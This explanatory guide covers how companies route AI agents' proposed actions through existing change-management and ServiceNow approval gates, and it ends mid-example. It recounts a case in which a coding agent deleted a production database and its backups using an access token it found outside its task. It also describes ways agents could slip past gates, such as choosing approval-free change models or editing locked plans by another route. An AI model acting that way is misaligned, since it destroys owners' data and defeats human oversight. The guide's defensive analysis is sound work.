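# Reusing IT change-management and business-process approvals for AI agents

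## What is an approval gate, and why reuse existing ones for AI agents?

An approval gate is a point in a process where a proposed action waits until an authorised person accepts or rejects it. Companies have long used these gates to control which employees can change a payroll system or approve a purchase. AI agents can now make such changes too, and some companies send the agents' proposals through the existing gates instead of building new ones.

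*Introducing Database Operations Agents* (Shivprasad and Mehta, 2026) describes a Google Cloud agent that reads a database's performance data, works out why it has slowed down and recommends a fix. For example, it might recommend turning on connection pooling, so that many users share a small set of open connections to the database. The agent explains its reasons and the effect it expects, and can then make the change itself "with your approval". A company using the agent has to decide whose approval is needed. It could be that of the engineer who asked the question, the administrator who looks after the database, or a committee that meets only at set times. For a change this small, the company might decide that no approval is needed.

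### From a tool call to a gate

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools that read or change other systems. The model itself only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a request that names a function and its input values. Ordinary software around the model then runs the function and returns the result. In the database case, most calls would only read data, such as the slowest queries or the memory use. The call that switches the pooling on is the one worth holding for approval.

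Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* explains how to hold a function call until a person approves it. A developer marks a function as needing approval. When the model calls that function, the agent's run ends with an approval request instead of an answer. The request contains the function's name and arguments. The application that started the run must then find a person, show them the request and pass back a yes or a no. *ApprovalAction*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, lists the fields of a fixed format for the reply, which include the word APPROVED or REJECTED and identifiers that tie the decision to one paused tool call.

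In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested AWS's DevOps Agent on a demonstration application with a broken network route. That week, the agent had gained the ability to change systems as well as read them. It investigated, wrote a plan to add the missing route and asked for approval. Takayama pressed Approve, the agent added the route, and the application recovered.

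Not everything that companies call human approval works like this. Bertram (2026), in *Azure Human Approvals*, imagines three teams who all say their agents need human approval. The first team posts a card in a chat channel, but no process is waiting for the answer. The second has a yes-or-no field that the calling software fills in. Bertram counts only the third team's arrangement as a gate, which stops the run before the tool call and resumes it only when an identified person decides.

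Even a genuine gate stops only the actions that pass through it. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, describes how a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a car rental platform, along with its backups. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access token, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Thirty hours later, the founder was still working to restore service. An approval rule on the tools a company intends its agent to use may well not cover actions the agent takes with a token it finds elsewhere.

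### Two older traditions

IT service management is the discipline of running computer systems as services that other people depend on. Its best-known guidance is ITIL, and ITIL 4 defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect a service, directly or indirectly. Turning on connection pooling and editing one line of a firewall rule are both changes. An incident is an unplanned interruption to a service or a loss of its quality, and changes are a common cause of incidents. Boston University accordingly tells its staff that the goal of change management is to protect the live environment. AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* quotes a broader purpose from ITIL, which is to get as many successful changes as possible by assessing risks, authorising changes and managing their schedule. The *ITIL 4 Foundation Glossary EN* (2024) uses the term "change authority" for the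 person or group responsible for authorising changes. This may be a single manager or a change advisory board (CAB), a group that meets to assess proposed changes.

The change fail rate is the share of changes put into production that cause an incident or need repair or reversal. In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey defines it for software as the share of deployments (releases into live use) that need immediate intervention afterwards, probably a reversal or a rushed repair.

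*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) describes business process management as the management of coordinated activities that together serve an organisation's goals, such as taking on a new supplier. Typically, a firm draws the process as a diagram, and a program called a process engine follows it, passing work between people and software. When the process reaches a user task, it waits for a person to complete a piece of work, which may be a decision. Calvanese and colleagues want the field to govern AI agents as well, because research on governing agents has not been linked to any established way of managing work. They distinguish automation, which carries out steps specified in advance, from agents, which choose their own steps within limits. This makes agents harder to govern, because the gates are placed when the diagram is drawn, and an agent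 may choose an action that the diagram does not contain.

### The case for reuse

Besides pausing the agent's work, an approval gate needs someone to maintain a list of who may approve what and who stands in when an approver is away. Requests have to reach the right person, someone has to follow up on unanswered ones, and an auditor has to be able to find the decision a year later. Agent platforms do not always supply all this. Bertram found that Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service has no approver role or built-in approval record, so customers must build both into their own applications. Existing change-management and business-process systems already have approver lists, queues, notifications and audit logs, and auditors are familiar with them.

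Automated software releases offer a precedent. GitLab, which sells tools for building and releasing programs, documents a release pipeline that pauses for a change request in ServiceNow, a widely used platform for managing IT work. Once somebody approves the request, the pipeline resumes and deploys to the live system. If an AI agent replaced the pipeline, the approver's part of the process would hardly need to change.

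Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* argues that customers of Jira, the company's work-tracking product, don't need a second control system just for AI. Jira can hold a piece of work until a named person signs off, and it records who decided and when. The same workflows, permissions and history apply whichever agent does the work. Atlassian has an interest in this argument because it sells Jira, but the saving is real for a firm that already runs its work there. A Microsoft training module similarly teaches developers to route agents' high-stakes actions through Power Automate and Teams, the company's existing products for workflows and messaging.

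*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) puts the approval gate in the software that runs the agent's tools rather than in an older system, with the explicit aim of eliminating external workflow engines. When a call needs approval, that software saves the complete call, sends a request to the approvers listed in the tool's policy, and lets the agent continue other work. After approval, it resumes from the saved copy, so the action has exactly the parameters the approver accepted. This is an advantage over a change ticket, whose description of the action may not quite match the command. The drawback is that somebody must maintain the list of approvers in each tool's policy, and a company that already keeps such a list elsewhere will have two.

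### Four jobs that a gate can do

An approval gate can serve several separate purposes. It can catch errors, coordinate timing so that one team's change does not take effect in the middle of another team's work, assign responsibility to somebody, and leave a record.

Suppose the connection-pooling change goes to a manager who knows very little about databases. She can still notice that the finance team closes its monthly accounts on that database tonight, and move the change to tomorrow. Her name on the request establishes who is accountable for it, and the system stores the request and her decision. None of this requires her to understand the change. But pooling may break an application that needs a database connection to itself, and she would have no way of knowing.

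DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, takes much the same view of advisory boards. It considers them good at announcing changes, but warns that people so far from the work might not understand what a change will do. It recommends keeping the boards for notification, coordination and large business trade-offs, and leaving detailed checks to the change author's colleagues and automated tests. Its researchers found no evidence that more formal, external review was associated with lower change fail rates. That finding concerns approval from outside the team, and an approver who knows the system well could do better than the manager in the example.

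Knowing the system is not always enough, though. In *The Last Human Gate*, a study of handing governance reviews to software, Canale (2026) points out that no reviewer can apply a policy correctly without a fact that the policy depends on. An approver who sees only a function's name and two arguments may lack such a fact. Canale also distinguishes examining a proposal from putting an authorised decision about it into effect. Someone who clicks Approve without reading puts a decision into effect without examining the proposal, and the log entry looks the same as a careful reviewer's.

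Gates assign responsibility well, but agents complicate this. Regulators commonly require segregation of duties, which means that someone other than a change's author must approve it. In Takayama's test, one person told the agent to carry out the plan and then pressed Approve. This met the rule if the agent counts as the author, but if the person instructing the agent is the author, one individual controlled the change from end to end, which the rule is meant to prevent. Atlassian describes an agent in Jira as acting on behalf of the person behind it, which favours the stricter reading. A company that adopts this reading will have to configure its gates so that people cannot approve what their own agents propose.

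### Approval rate and catch rate

Approval systems make decisions easy to count. The approval rate is the share of requests reaching a gate that people accept. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that the gate stops or gets corrected, so calculating it requires knowing which proposals were harmful.

| | Accepted | Rejected or sent back |
|---|---|---|
| **Good proposal** | The change goes ahead, as it should | False alarm: useful work waits or never happens |
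| **Bad proposal** | Miss: the harm reaches the live system | Catch: the gate prevents the harm |

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of which would do harm. One reviewer rejects exactly those 20. Another rejects 20 harmless proposals and approves all the harmful ones. Both have an approval rate of 98%, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second has a catch rate of zero.

More generally, let *h* be the share of proposals that are harmful, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of good proposals that reviewers turn down. Then:

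approval rate = 1 − *hc* − (1 − *h*)*f*

A log of decisions gives the left-hand side of the equation but none of the three quantities on the right. Reviewers cannot have caught more harmful proposals than they rejected, so if *h* is known, the catch rate *c* is at most (1 − approval rate) / *h*. For example, if 2% of proposals are harmful and reviewers accept 99.5% of all proposals, they caught at most a quarter of the harmful ones. This limit fails when the log keeps only final decisions, because a reviewer who sends a proposal back, gets it corrected and then accepts it has caught an error, but the log shows only an approval.

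The change fail rate covers only the changes that went ahead, so it can't show how well reviewers catch harmful proposals. If a reviewer rejects 18 of the 20 harmful proposals in the same 1,000 and approves the rest, two of the 982 approved changes fail, or about 0.2%. A company whose agent makes only two harmful proposals in 1,000 and whose reviewers approve everything also has a change fail rate of 0.2%. The rejected proposals don't help either, because nobody carries them out to see whether they would have failed.

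Measuring a catch rate directly requires knowing the right answers beforehand. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game whose designer knew which commands were threats. Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock, and over some 409,000 decisions the average player missed a third of the threats. Seven per cent of players approved every command and so caught no threats. Another 35.2% caught every threat, some by blocking everything, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five of the safe commands. About a third of the game's commands were threats, but threats are rare at work, so the players' miss rate is a poor guide to how often an approver in a company would miss one.

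## How does a change advisory board approve a change?

A change advisory board (CAB) typically meets once a week to review written requests, each describing a change a team wants to make to a live system. Members question whoever presents each request, then approve it, reject it or ask for more information. Much of the work happens before and after the meeting. Most of the procedure comes from ITIL.

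### From advice to approval

The British government's Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency developed ITIL, originally short for Information Technology Infrastructure Library, in the 1980s, as government came to depend on computers. According to Hanna and Rance's *ITIL® glossary and abbreviations* (2011), the guidance passed to another government owner and then, in 2010, to the Cabinet Office. The company Axelos took it over in 2013, and the examinations firm PeopleCert now owns it. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) repeats Axelos's figure that at least 90% of the Fortune 500 have adopted ITIL. Axelos was selling ITIL at the time, and a firm can count as an adopter while using very little of it.

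ITIL gave the board an advisory role. According to the ITIL glossary wording in CERN's service archive, the board "advises the Change Manager" on assessing, prioritising and scheduling changes. The change manager runs the process, and the board's members usually come from IT, the business and outside suppliers. Under this definition, the change manager could go ahead with a change despite the board's objections.

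IT Process Maps' *Change Management*, which sets out ITIL's second version, describes an Emergency Committee that the change manager convenes for urgent changes when there is no time to gather the full board. This smaller group did have the power to approve these changes. Many organisations now call it an emergency CAB.

In practice, many organisations gave the ordinary board that power too. St George's, University of London's *IS Change Management Process* (2022) makes it "the approving body for all Change Requests". At Queen Mary University of London, the board advises the change manager on larger changes and also has authority over them. In the glossary of the University of Houston's *IT Change Management Committee (CMC)*, the change manager "authorizes all changes" and the board "approves" those of medium or high risk, so it is unclear who decides when they disagree.

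A change advisory board can both advise the change manager on larger changes and have authority over them. In the glossary of the University of Houston's *IT Change Management Committee (CMC)*, the change manager "authorizes all changes" while the board "approves" those of medium or high risk, so it is unclear who decides when they disagree.

Axelos (2023) wrote that the change advisory board (CAB) was often "sadly and wrongly morphed into a Change Approval Board". Puppet and CircleCI describe large companies that ended up with entire teams just to manage the flow of changes. No outside standard required this. ISO/IEC 20000, the international standard for IT service management, doesn't specifically mention a CAB, according to Advisera's *Change Advisory Board in ITIL*.

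ITIL 4, published in 2019, renamed the practice "change enablement" and gave the decision to a change authority, which Atlassian says can be a peer reviewer. Metro State University's *Change Enablement* explains that a board may still advise on high-impact changes, but that ITIL 4 encourages organisations to spread authorisation out, for instance through peer review or automated testing. EasyVista, which sells service-management software, says the change advisory board is now hard to find in ITIL 4's guidance. A company that sends every agent's proposal to a board is therefore following an older practice and can't really cite current ITIL as the reason.

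### One change from request to review

Mojaloop's *Change management* sets out a full procedure for organisations that run payment hubs on Mojaloop's open-source software. Suppose an engineer at one of these organisations wants to turn on connection pooling for a database, and this is a normal change, meaning it needs its own assessment.

The engineer first writes a request for change, which gives the reason for the change, its likely impact and its risks. The request comes with a runbook, which lists the steps for making and undoing the change. Mojaloop also asks for evidence that the change worked in a test environment without breaking anything else, and for a plan for testing the live system afterwards.

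The next step is to classify the change. Mojaloop divides normal changes into minor ones, which have low impact and risk, and major ones, which could interrupt a live service. If turning on pooling means restarting the database, the downtime probably makes the change major. For a major change, the engineer has to give five working days' notice instead of three, get approval from management as well as the board, and supply a more detailed proposal on costs, benefits and risks.

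A change coordinator links the request to the systems it affects and assesses what could go wrong. For pooling, that means finding every application that uses the database. The coordinator also reviews the plan for backing out, which Hanna and Rance define as restoring a service to an earlier baseline. Backing out of pooling may only require switching it off. A change that deletes or converts data is much harder to reverse, and its back-out plan can restore only what the latest backup contains. Before the request reaches the board, an approver responsible for the affected area checks that it is complete and ready for a decision.

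Board members receive the request before the meeting. Somebody has to attend to represent it, and if nobody does, the board doesn't discuss or approve the change. A company that puts an agent's requests through this procedure would have to name a person to represent them.

Organisations differ over whether to test a change before or after the board meets. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *IT Change Management*, since replaced by a fourth edition (2026), puts testing after the board's authorisation, with a further approval before the change goes live. Mojaloop asks for results from the test environment with the change request. A board that meets before the tests can judge only the test plan, so a later approver has to look at the results.

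Once the board approves the change, it goes into the schedule with a date and a named person to carry it out. Mojaloop requires a second person to validate the work and requires the team to notify everyone affected when the change window opens and when it closes. If the tests on the live system fail, the team follows the back-out plan.

The last step is the post-implementation review, which at Mojaloop is part of the board's weekly meeting. The IIA suggests asking whether the change succeeded, whether people followed the process and how far the work differed from the plan. The third question matters because the board approved a description of the change, and the person who made it may have done something slightly different.

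### What the board can and cannot see

Puppet and CircleCI distinguish changes written mainly in code from changes written mainly in prose. A team can test code automatically, and a reviewer can compare it line by line with the previous version. Prose can't be run and tested, so a board reading "enable connection pooling on the orders database, Saturday 22:00, low risk" has to trust that the summary is accurate and leaves out nothing important.

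The engineer who writes a change request can only list the risks they know about. If they don't know that the payroll application needs a dedicated database connection, the request won't mention it, and the test environment may not include payroll. The board will catch the mistake only if one of its members happens to know about the requirement.

Bringing in experts helps, but only to a limited extent. Under Mojaloop's procedure, the technical expert who writes the implementation, testing and recovery plans may also attend the meeting to answer questions about them. Members who lack that expertise then have to rely on the author's explanation to check the plans. Puppet and CircleCI, like DORA, worry that boards are often too far removed from the work.

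The board also decides days before the change happens, so it can't know whether the database will be healthy on Saturday night. Mojaloop deals with this by having the team check the latest results of a standard set of tests after approval, before starting the change.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

A board could not do all this for every password reset and software patch. ITIL therefore sorts changes into three classes, and only normal changes go through the whole procedure. Mojaloop's version looks like this:

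| Class | What qualifies | Who approves | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Low, well-understood risk and proven, documented steps | The board, once, in advance | 3 working days |
| Normal (minor) | Low impact and risk, but not routine | The board, with business approvers where relevant | 3 working days |
| Normal (major) | High risk, and could interrupt a live service | The board and management | 5 working days |
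| Emergency | Linked to an incident of the highest severity | An emergency board or the business owner | As soon as possible |

Change management handles large numbers of similar changes by pre-authorising them as standard changes. Suppose a team applies the same kind of patch to 60 servers a week. At five minutes each, the board would spend five hours a week on patches and would soon stop reviewing them carefully. If it pre-authorises the patching procedure instead, it can study the procedure properly once, and the team can then follow it 60 times a week without asking for approval.

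Mojaloop lets a team apply for standard status after at least three successful minor changes. Three successes are weak evidence by themselves, because a procedure that fails one time in ten will still succeed three times in a row about 73% of the time. Safety therefore has to come mostly from the other conditions, especially the requirement that the risk be low, since an occasional failure then does little damage.

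The IIA's guide describes two more ways to reduce the number of decisions. A "blanket" change is a single ticket, perhaps opened monthly, that covers a group of similar changes, such as updates to firewall rules. In a "bot-driven" change, a tool moves software from one environment to the next without further human involvement. Change management therefore included automated changes before AI agents arrived, but the bots followed fixed steps. An agent that can only run the approved patching script fits the standard class well, but one that can choose how to speed up a slow database does not. Even if each action the second agent takes looks routine, nobody has assessed the combination.

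Emergency changes leave too little time for the usual assessment. At Washington University in St. Louis, WashU IT requires one representative from every functional area to review and approve an emergency change within 24 hours. That keeps the cross-team check, but 24 hours is a long time if customers can't pay. Mojaloop's option of asking only the business owner is faster but draws on less knowledge.

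Engineers may also label an ordinary change an emergency to avoid waiting out five days' notice. Mojaloop guards against this by accepting an emergency change only if it is linked to a ticket for a top-severity incident. The IIA suggests reporting the number of emergency changes to senior management, who can ask why if it rises.

### Calendars and freezes

Some changes are safe individually but harmful together. For example, a company's network team might plan to move all traffic to the second data centre on Saturday night while it replaces equipment at the first. The database team might plan to take the second centre's database offline that same night, expecting the first centre to carry the load. Both teams have tested their work and written good requests, but if both changes go ahead, the company will have no working database.

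A shared change calendar gives people a chance to notice when two changes clash. The University of Houston keeps a "Forward Schedule of Changes" that lists all requests and their proposed dates, while the IIA recommends publishing a schedule of approved changes. Houston's approach should reveal clashes sooner, because requests appear on the schedule before they are approved.

Even so, the calendar shows only that two changes are scheduled for the same night. Software can flag two entries that name the same system, but it will miss a conflict if the network team listed its routers and the database team listed its server. To catch that conflict, someone has to know that one depends on the other, or the company needs an accurate record of its dependencies.

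Some changes may also never reach the calendar. The IIA warns that software vendors sometimes push patches automatically, outside the customer's schedule. An agent that adjusts a database overnight could also make a change that isn't on the calendar, unless the software around it adds an entry. Missing entries also matter after a failure, because one of the first things staff check is what changed recently. The IIA notes that good change records let them rule changes in or out early, which shortens the repair.

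A freeze is a period in which a company allows only emergency changes. A retailer might freeze its payment systems from late November until January, and a finance department might ask for a freeze while it closes the annual accounts. A failure in December would cost the retailer far more than one in October, even though a sound change is no more likely to fail then.

Freezes also have drawbacks. Changes pile up and then go live close together when the freeze ends, which makes any fault harder to trace. Security patches may have to wait too, leaving known weaknesses open, so a sensible freeze has an exception for urgent ones. But a freeze is unusually easy to apply to agents. The software that runs an agent's tools could check today's date against a list of freeze dates and block every change during a freeze, without anyone having to make a judgement.

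### The case for boards

Defenders of boards first point out that no team knows everything that depends on its systems. Microsoft's *Change and Configuration SMF Overview* defines a CAB as a cross-functional group that evaluates, among other things, a change's "potential impacts to other systems or processes". In the pooling example, this is the argument for including the payroll application's owner in the review. Neither the engineer nor a teammate would be likely to know about payroll's special connection, however carefully they read the request.

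Boards can also settle conflicts between teams. If two teams want to make changes on the same Saturday night, each has good reasons to put its own first, and neither has the authority to reschedule the other's. Under the IIA's sample procedure, the board ranks each request against the other pending requests. According to the guide, changes made without the board are more likely to disrupt a critical business activity.

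A board also provides accountability, including the segregation of duties that regulators commonly require. This matters most for systems that feed a company's financial statements, because laws such as the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act require controls over financial reporting. A board's minutes are one way to show an auditor who authorised what, but Puppet and CircleCI argue that companies can often satisfy the regulations with automated deployment, a review by someone other than the code's author, and good logs.

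A board might also improve changes that it doesn't reject. An engineer who expects questions from the board may write a better back-out plan, or discover while writing it that the change can't be undone. A count of rejected requests would not include this benefit.

These arguments are reasonable, but the documents that make them contain few measurements. The University of Ottawa (2022) states an expectation, that change management "should reduce risk". The IIA associates effective change management with less downtime and less unplanned work, but gives no figures. It is also describing the whole process, including tests, back-out plans and monitoring, so an organisation could see all those benefits without knowing whether the board's meeting contributed to them.

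### ITIL Version 5 and AI

PeopleCert announced ITIL (Version 5) in January 2026. ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained* reproduces the new version's definition of change enablement, which is almost identical to ITIL 4's. The definition mentions neither boards nor AI, and does not specify who or what may authorise a change.

The detailed advice is in ITIL's separate practice guides. In ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained*, the ITIL architect Roman Jouravlev writes that the ITIL 4 guides carry over unchanged until an update in the second half of 2026, which will add established uses of AI to selected practices. In EasyVista's later *Inside ITIL 5* (2026), he expects the update to cover AI in all 34 practices and to come out by the end of the year. A separate publication on AI governance assumes that a company's existing technology governance will probably not be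 sufficient for AI.

That fits what the consultant Nizar Makram said in a PeopleCert webinar, summarised in *Evolving with confidence*. Makram would keep existing governance structures, but thinks that systems making autonomous decisions need new approaches to accountability and oversight. This is a sensible starting point, though it leaves open whether an agent may submit a change request and who should be accountable for that request.

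The more concrete advice is about using AI as an assistant. Alstrom (2026), in *ITIL 5, AI, and the New Shape of Change Enablement*, imagines a small IT team updating a business application. An AI assistant prompts the team to consider risks, produces a checklist for reversing the change and drafts a message to users. The team corrects and completes the drafts, then makes the change itself. This is probably an improvement for a team that would otherwise have written no plan for reversing the change.

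If an agent proposes the change, writes the risk assessment and drafts the back-out plan, the board would be relying on the agent's account of its own proposal, as it now relies on the engineer's. But an engineer can attend the meeting and admit to being unsure about the effect on payroll. If the agent's request looks complete and is well written, and the person sent to represent it knows only what it contains, the board may have no way to discover what the agent missed.

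## How does ServiceNow run approvals, and where do AI agents enter?

In ServiceNow, a change request is a database record, and each person's approval is another record linked to it. Administrators write rules that determine whose approval a change needs, and the software moves the change forward or back as approvers respond. The rules can also approve a change without anyone reading it, so sending an agent's proposals through ServiceNow doesn't guarantee that a person will check them.

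### The change request and its approvals

ServiceNow's *State progression for normal, standard, and emergency changes* (2026) lists seven states for a normal change: New, Assess, Authorize, Scheduled, Implement, Review and Closed. The requester fills in the record in New. Colleagues review the technical details in Assess, and the change manager and the CAB give final authorisation in Authorize. The change then waits in Scheduled for its start date. After it is carried out in Implement, the requester records in Review whether it succeeded.

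If the approvers reject a normal change, it returns to the New state, according to ServiceNow's *Legacy* (2026), a guide to the older version of these states. The requester can then correct and resubmit it. A requester who spots a mistake before the decision can also move the change back to New, which cancels the pending approvals and restarts the workflow.

ServiceNow stores approval records in a table called sysapproval_approver. When a workflow reaches an approval gate, it creates records there and waits. ServiceNow's *Ask for Approval action* (2025) describes a ready-made step for this, in which an administrator chooses the approvers and a rule for combining their answers. The rule can require approval from one person, everyone, or a certain number or percentage of the approvers.

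This rule strongly affects what the gate can catch. Under "anyone approves", a single approval lets the change through even if other people reject it, as ServiceNow's *Approval* warns. Suppose five people review a faulty change, and each has an independent 50% chance of noticing the fault and rejecting the change. If all five must approve, the fault gets through only when all five miss it, about 3% of the time. If one approval is enough and the step keeps waiting after a rejection, the fault gets through when at least one person misses it, about 97% of the time. Real colleagues tend to overlook the same things, so the true difference would be smaller.

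Administrators also decide what happens when nobody answers. In ServiceNow's example, the software approves a request about an incident if the manager doesn't respond within one business day. The same guide recommends adding a rule that rejects unanswered requests, which is safer but may hold up useful work. Anyone who calculates an approval rate from these records needs to know which setting the company chose, since some approvals may only mean that nobody replied.

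### How ServiceNow picks the approvers

A ServiceNow change approval policy consists of inputs, decisions and approval definitions (*Change approval policies*, 2026). Inputs are facts about the change, such as its state and risk. A decision is a condition on those facts, and its approval definition specifies what to do if the condition holds.

Occhialin, a ServiceNow employee, describes the approval policy for normal changes that came with an earlier release. In the Assess state, the change needs approval from the assignment group, the team responsible for it. In the Authorize state, it needs approval from the CAB if the risk is moderate or high. If the risk is low, the team's manager can give the final authorisation instead, and a manager who already approved the change in Assess doesn't have to approve it again. A low-risk change can therefore reach the Scheduled state with a single manager's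 approval. The assignment group may also include the requester, so a company that needs segregation of duties should check that requesters can't approve their own changes.

A policy can also approve or reject a change automatically. Occhialin suggests automatic approval for a team that has met an agreed standard for testing its software. ServiceNow still records an approver, whom the administrator selects in advance. In a guide from mid-2026, a ServiceNow employee posting as gregmorriso sets up automatic approval for low-risk cloud changes in the name of the team's manager. The approval record would then name a manager who may never have seen the request. A separate log of applied policies shows which rule approved the change, so an auditor has to check both the log and the approval record.

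### Change models and risk scores

A change model is a template for handling one kind of change. It sets the states the change goes through, the conditions for moving between them and the approval policy. ServiceNow's *Change model management* (2026) lists models for ITIL's normal, standard and emergency changes, and others for purposes such as patching and cloud infrastructure. The model for application changes skips the assessment state. Which model is used therefore partly determines how a change is approved, so a company may not want to let an agent choose the model.

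gregmorriso's guide builds a model for setting up new cloud resources. Low-risk requests go straight from New to Implement, while moderate-risk and high-risk ones go to the CAB. The model's description warns people not to use it for changing existing live systems, but the conditions in the guide only check that the requester has filled in certain fields and that the risk level is right for the next step. An agent that ignored the description could file the wrong kind of change and still meet every condition.

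The same guide recommends that boards handle only 5–15% of changes, but gives no evidence for that range. A company that follows this recommendation relies on the risk rating to pick out the changes that need a board.

ServiceNow can rate a change's risk with a calculator that applies an administrator's rules to the record, or with a questionnaire for the person requesting the change. If a company uses both, the software takes the higher rating, according to ServiceNow's *Risk assessment* (2026). Stanford's questionnaire has five weighted questions, and Stanford University IT's *Change Impacts and Risks* explains that the resulting level lets the board concentrate on changes in the top two categories.

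The calculator checks its rules in order and stops at the first match, according to ServiceNow's *Add or modify risk and impact conditions* (2026). Suppose rule 10 rates every change to a test server as low-risk, and rule 20 rates every change to a firewall as high-risk. A firewall change on a test server would be rated low-risk, because the calculator would never reach rule 20. An administrator who notices the problem can fix it by reversing the order.

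Companies with the ITSM Professional subscription can also use the change success score, which summarises how well a team's past changes went. ServiceNow's *Success score calculation* (2026) gives the default points for each outcome. Let *s* be the number of successful changes, *w* the number that succeeded with issues and *f* the number that failed. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the numbers of incidents of first, second and third priority that the changes caused. The team's points are then:

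3*s* − 2*w* − 5*f* − 10*p*₁ − 5*p*₂ − 2*p*₃

According to *Change Success Score*, an older post by gregmorriso, every team starts with a score of 500. A score of 600 to 699 counts as high, and 700 or more counts as excellent. An approval policy can use the score to require extra approvals or to waive human approval.

The default points penalize failure lightly. If a team starts at 500 and makes 100 changes, of which 90 succeed and ten fail without causing incidents, it gains 270 points and loses 50, finishing on 720, or "excellent". If each of the ten failures also caused a top-priority incident, the team would lose another 100 points and finish on 620, which still counts as high. This assumes that points add up over time, as gregmorriso's post implies, and companies can change the values. But a score that rises with the number of successes is a poor basis for trusting an agent, because an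 agent could lift its team from 500 to 701 by making 67 trivial changes in a day, and the team's next change might be much riskier.

### Three ways an agent can take part

An agent can draft a change request for people to approve, pause for a person's permission before it uses a tool, or act through an integration that opens a change record automatically. A company can combine these, but the approver reviews something different in each case.

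| What the agent does | What the approver sees | Who appears as requester | Does approval fix what will run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a change request | The usual request, with plans the agent wrote | Normally the person who asked for the draft | No, somebody still has to follow the plan |
| Asks before using a tool | A question about the next step, and the steps so far | The person who started the agent, or the agent's own account | Largely, if the tool's inputs are specific |
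| Acts through an integration | The fields that the integration filled in | Usually the integration's account | Only if the integration runs exactly what the record identifies |

#### Drafting the request

ServiceNow's *Change request plans AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that reads an existing change request and drafts the implementation, back-out and test plans, the justification, and an analysis of risk and impact. The agent shows the user each draft in turn, revises it if the user asks, and saves it to the change request once the user agrees. An earlier version based its plans on similar past changes, according to ServiceNow's *IT Service Management AI agent collection Generate change request plans agentic workflow* (2025).

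The request then goes through the same approval policy as any other. ServiceNow's *In-product experience for agentic workflows* (2025) describes a label under fields that AI has modified, which approvers may see. The label shows where the text came from, but not whether the engineer checked it before accepting it.

Approving a written plan doesn't stop somebody from departing from it, but ServiceNow's latest release, Brazil, makes it easier to keep the plan itself from changing. ServiceNow's *Change Management release notes* (2026) describe a new way to make fields read-only in particular states, so a company could lock the plan once the board has approved it. The rule applies to the form that people fill in, but an agent may update the record by another route. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* (2025) describe a setting, off by default, that applies form rules such as required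 fields to updates made by AI. A company that wants to lock its plans should test whether an agent can still edit them.

The drafting agent relies on a person to review its drafts, but there may not always be one. Fortune (2026) reports that ServiceNow is expanding a range of AI "specialists" that complete work themselves instead of assisting employees. Administrators can let these specialists use the change-planning agent, though this is off by default. A company that turns it on would have to make sure a person still reads the plans before the request goes to its approvers.

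#### Asking before using a tool

Administrators can set an agent's tools to run in autonomous or supervised mode. A supervised tool needs a person's input while the agent runs, and ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* (2026, updated for the Brazil release) suggests this mode for sensitive or critical actions. When a workflow starts the agent, the administrator can name a supervisor to review and authorise its actions (ServiceNow, *Use an AI agent action*). The supervisor sees the agent's questions and completed steps in a panel beside the record. Others can read the questions, but only the supervisor can answer them.

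This pause puts the decision closer to the agent's action than a change request does. Just before the agent restarts a server, for example, the supervisor can look at the results of its earlier steps and decide whether to allow the restart. But the pause doesn't by itself provide a risk rating, a check of the change calendar or consultation with another team. A company that also wants those checks still needs a change request, and has to make the tool wait until the request is approved.

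In supervised mode, a supervisor approves the tool's inputs, which may not determine exactly what the tool will do. According to ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent*, a tool that deletes records takes a condition for choosing them, such as "every server marked as retired". If somebody wrongly marks a live server as retired before the tool runs, the tool will delete that server's record too, even though the supervisor approved only the condition. A tool that deletes one record by its number is much less likely to delete something the supervisor didn't expect.

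An agent's settings determine whose name appears on its work. By default, an agent runs as the person who invoked it and has that person's roles, according to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*. It can instead run as an "AI user", which Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes as a new type of user account. A separate account makes the agent's work easier to find in the records, but it may have access that the person using the agent lacks. Other permissions control who can start an agent, and ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* notes that they don't limit what the agent can do once it is running.

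A separate account for the agent can also hide a breach of segregation of duties. If one person instructs an agent and then approves its plan, as in Takayama's test, the requester and approver will have different names, so a check that compares only those names will pass. The check would also have to compare the approver with the person who started the agent.

#### Opening a record through an integration

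Release pipelines already open change requests automatically, as in the GitLab example, and ServiceNow supplies change models for them. An agent could use the same connection. The approver would see whatever the integration puts into the record, so if the agent described the change vaguely, the request would be vague too. The approval determines what will run only if the record identifies something exact, such as one version of a program, and the pipeline then releases only that version.

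The Brazil release lets administrators choose which change model ServiceNow applies when other software creates a change request. This is useful for agents because some models require no approval. ServiceNow's *Change models* describes one, Change Registration, that simply records changes from an external system. That may be reasonable if the external system has its own approval step, but otherwise the company will be recording changes that nobody approved.

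When ServiceNow detects an unauthorised change to a component of an application, it can open an emergency change request for people to approve or reject after the change has been made. This might reveal an agent that had gained access to a system on its own, as the one at PocketOS did. But rejecting the request wouldn't undo the harm, so the reviewer would have to arrange a repair.

The Brazil release also adds a "change lockdown", which lets change managers pause changes already under way, for instance during a major outage. A lockdown pauses an agent only if the software that runs its tools checks the change record before each action. If the software checks only at the start, the agent may keep working while the record is on hold.

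### A server upgrade from draft to approval

Suppose an engineer wants to upgrade the operating system on a server that runs a company's warehouse application. She opens a normal change request, enters the server's name and her team's, and asks the change-planning agent for the rest. It drafts the following:

- **Implementation plan:** Take a snapshot (a complete copy) of the server's disk, move users to the standby server, install the upgrade, restart and move users back.
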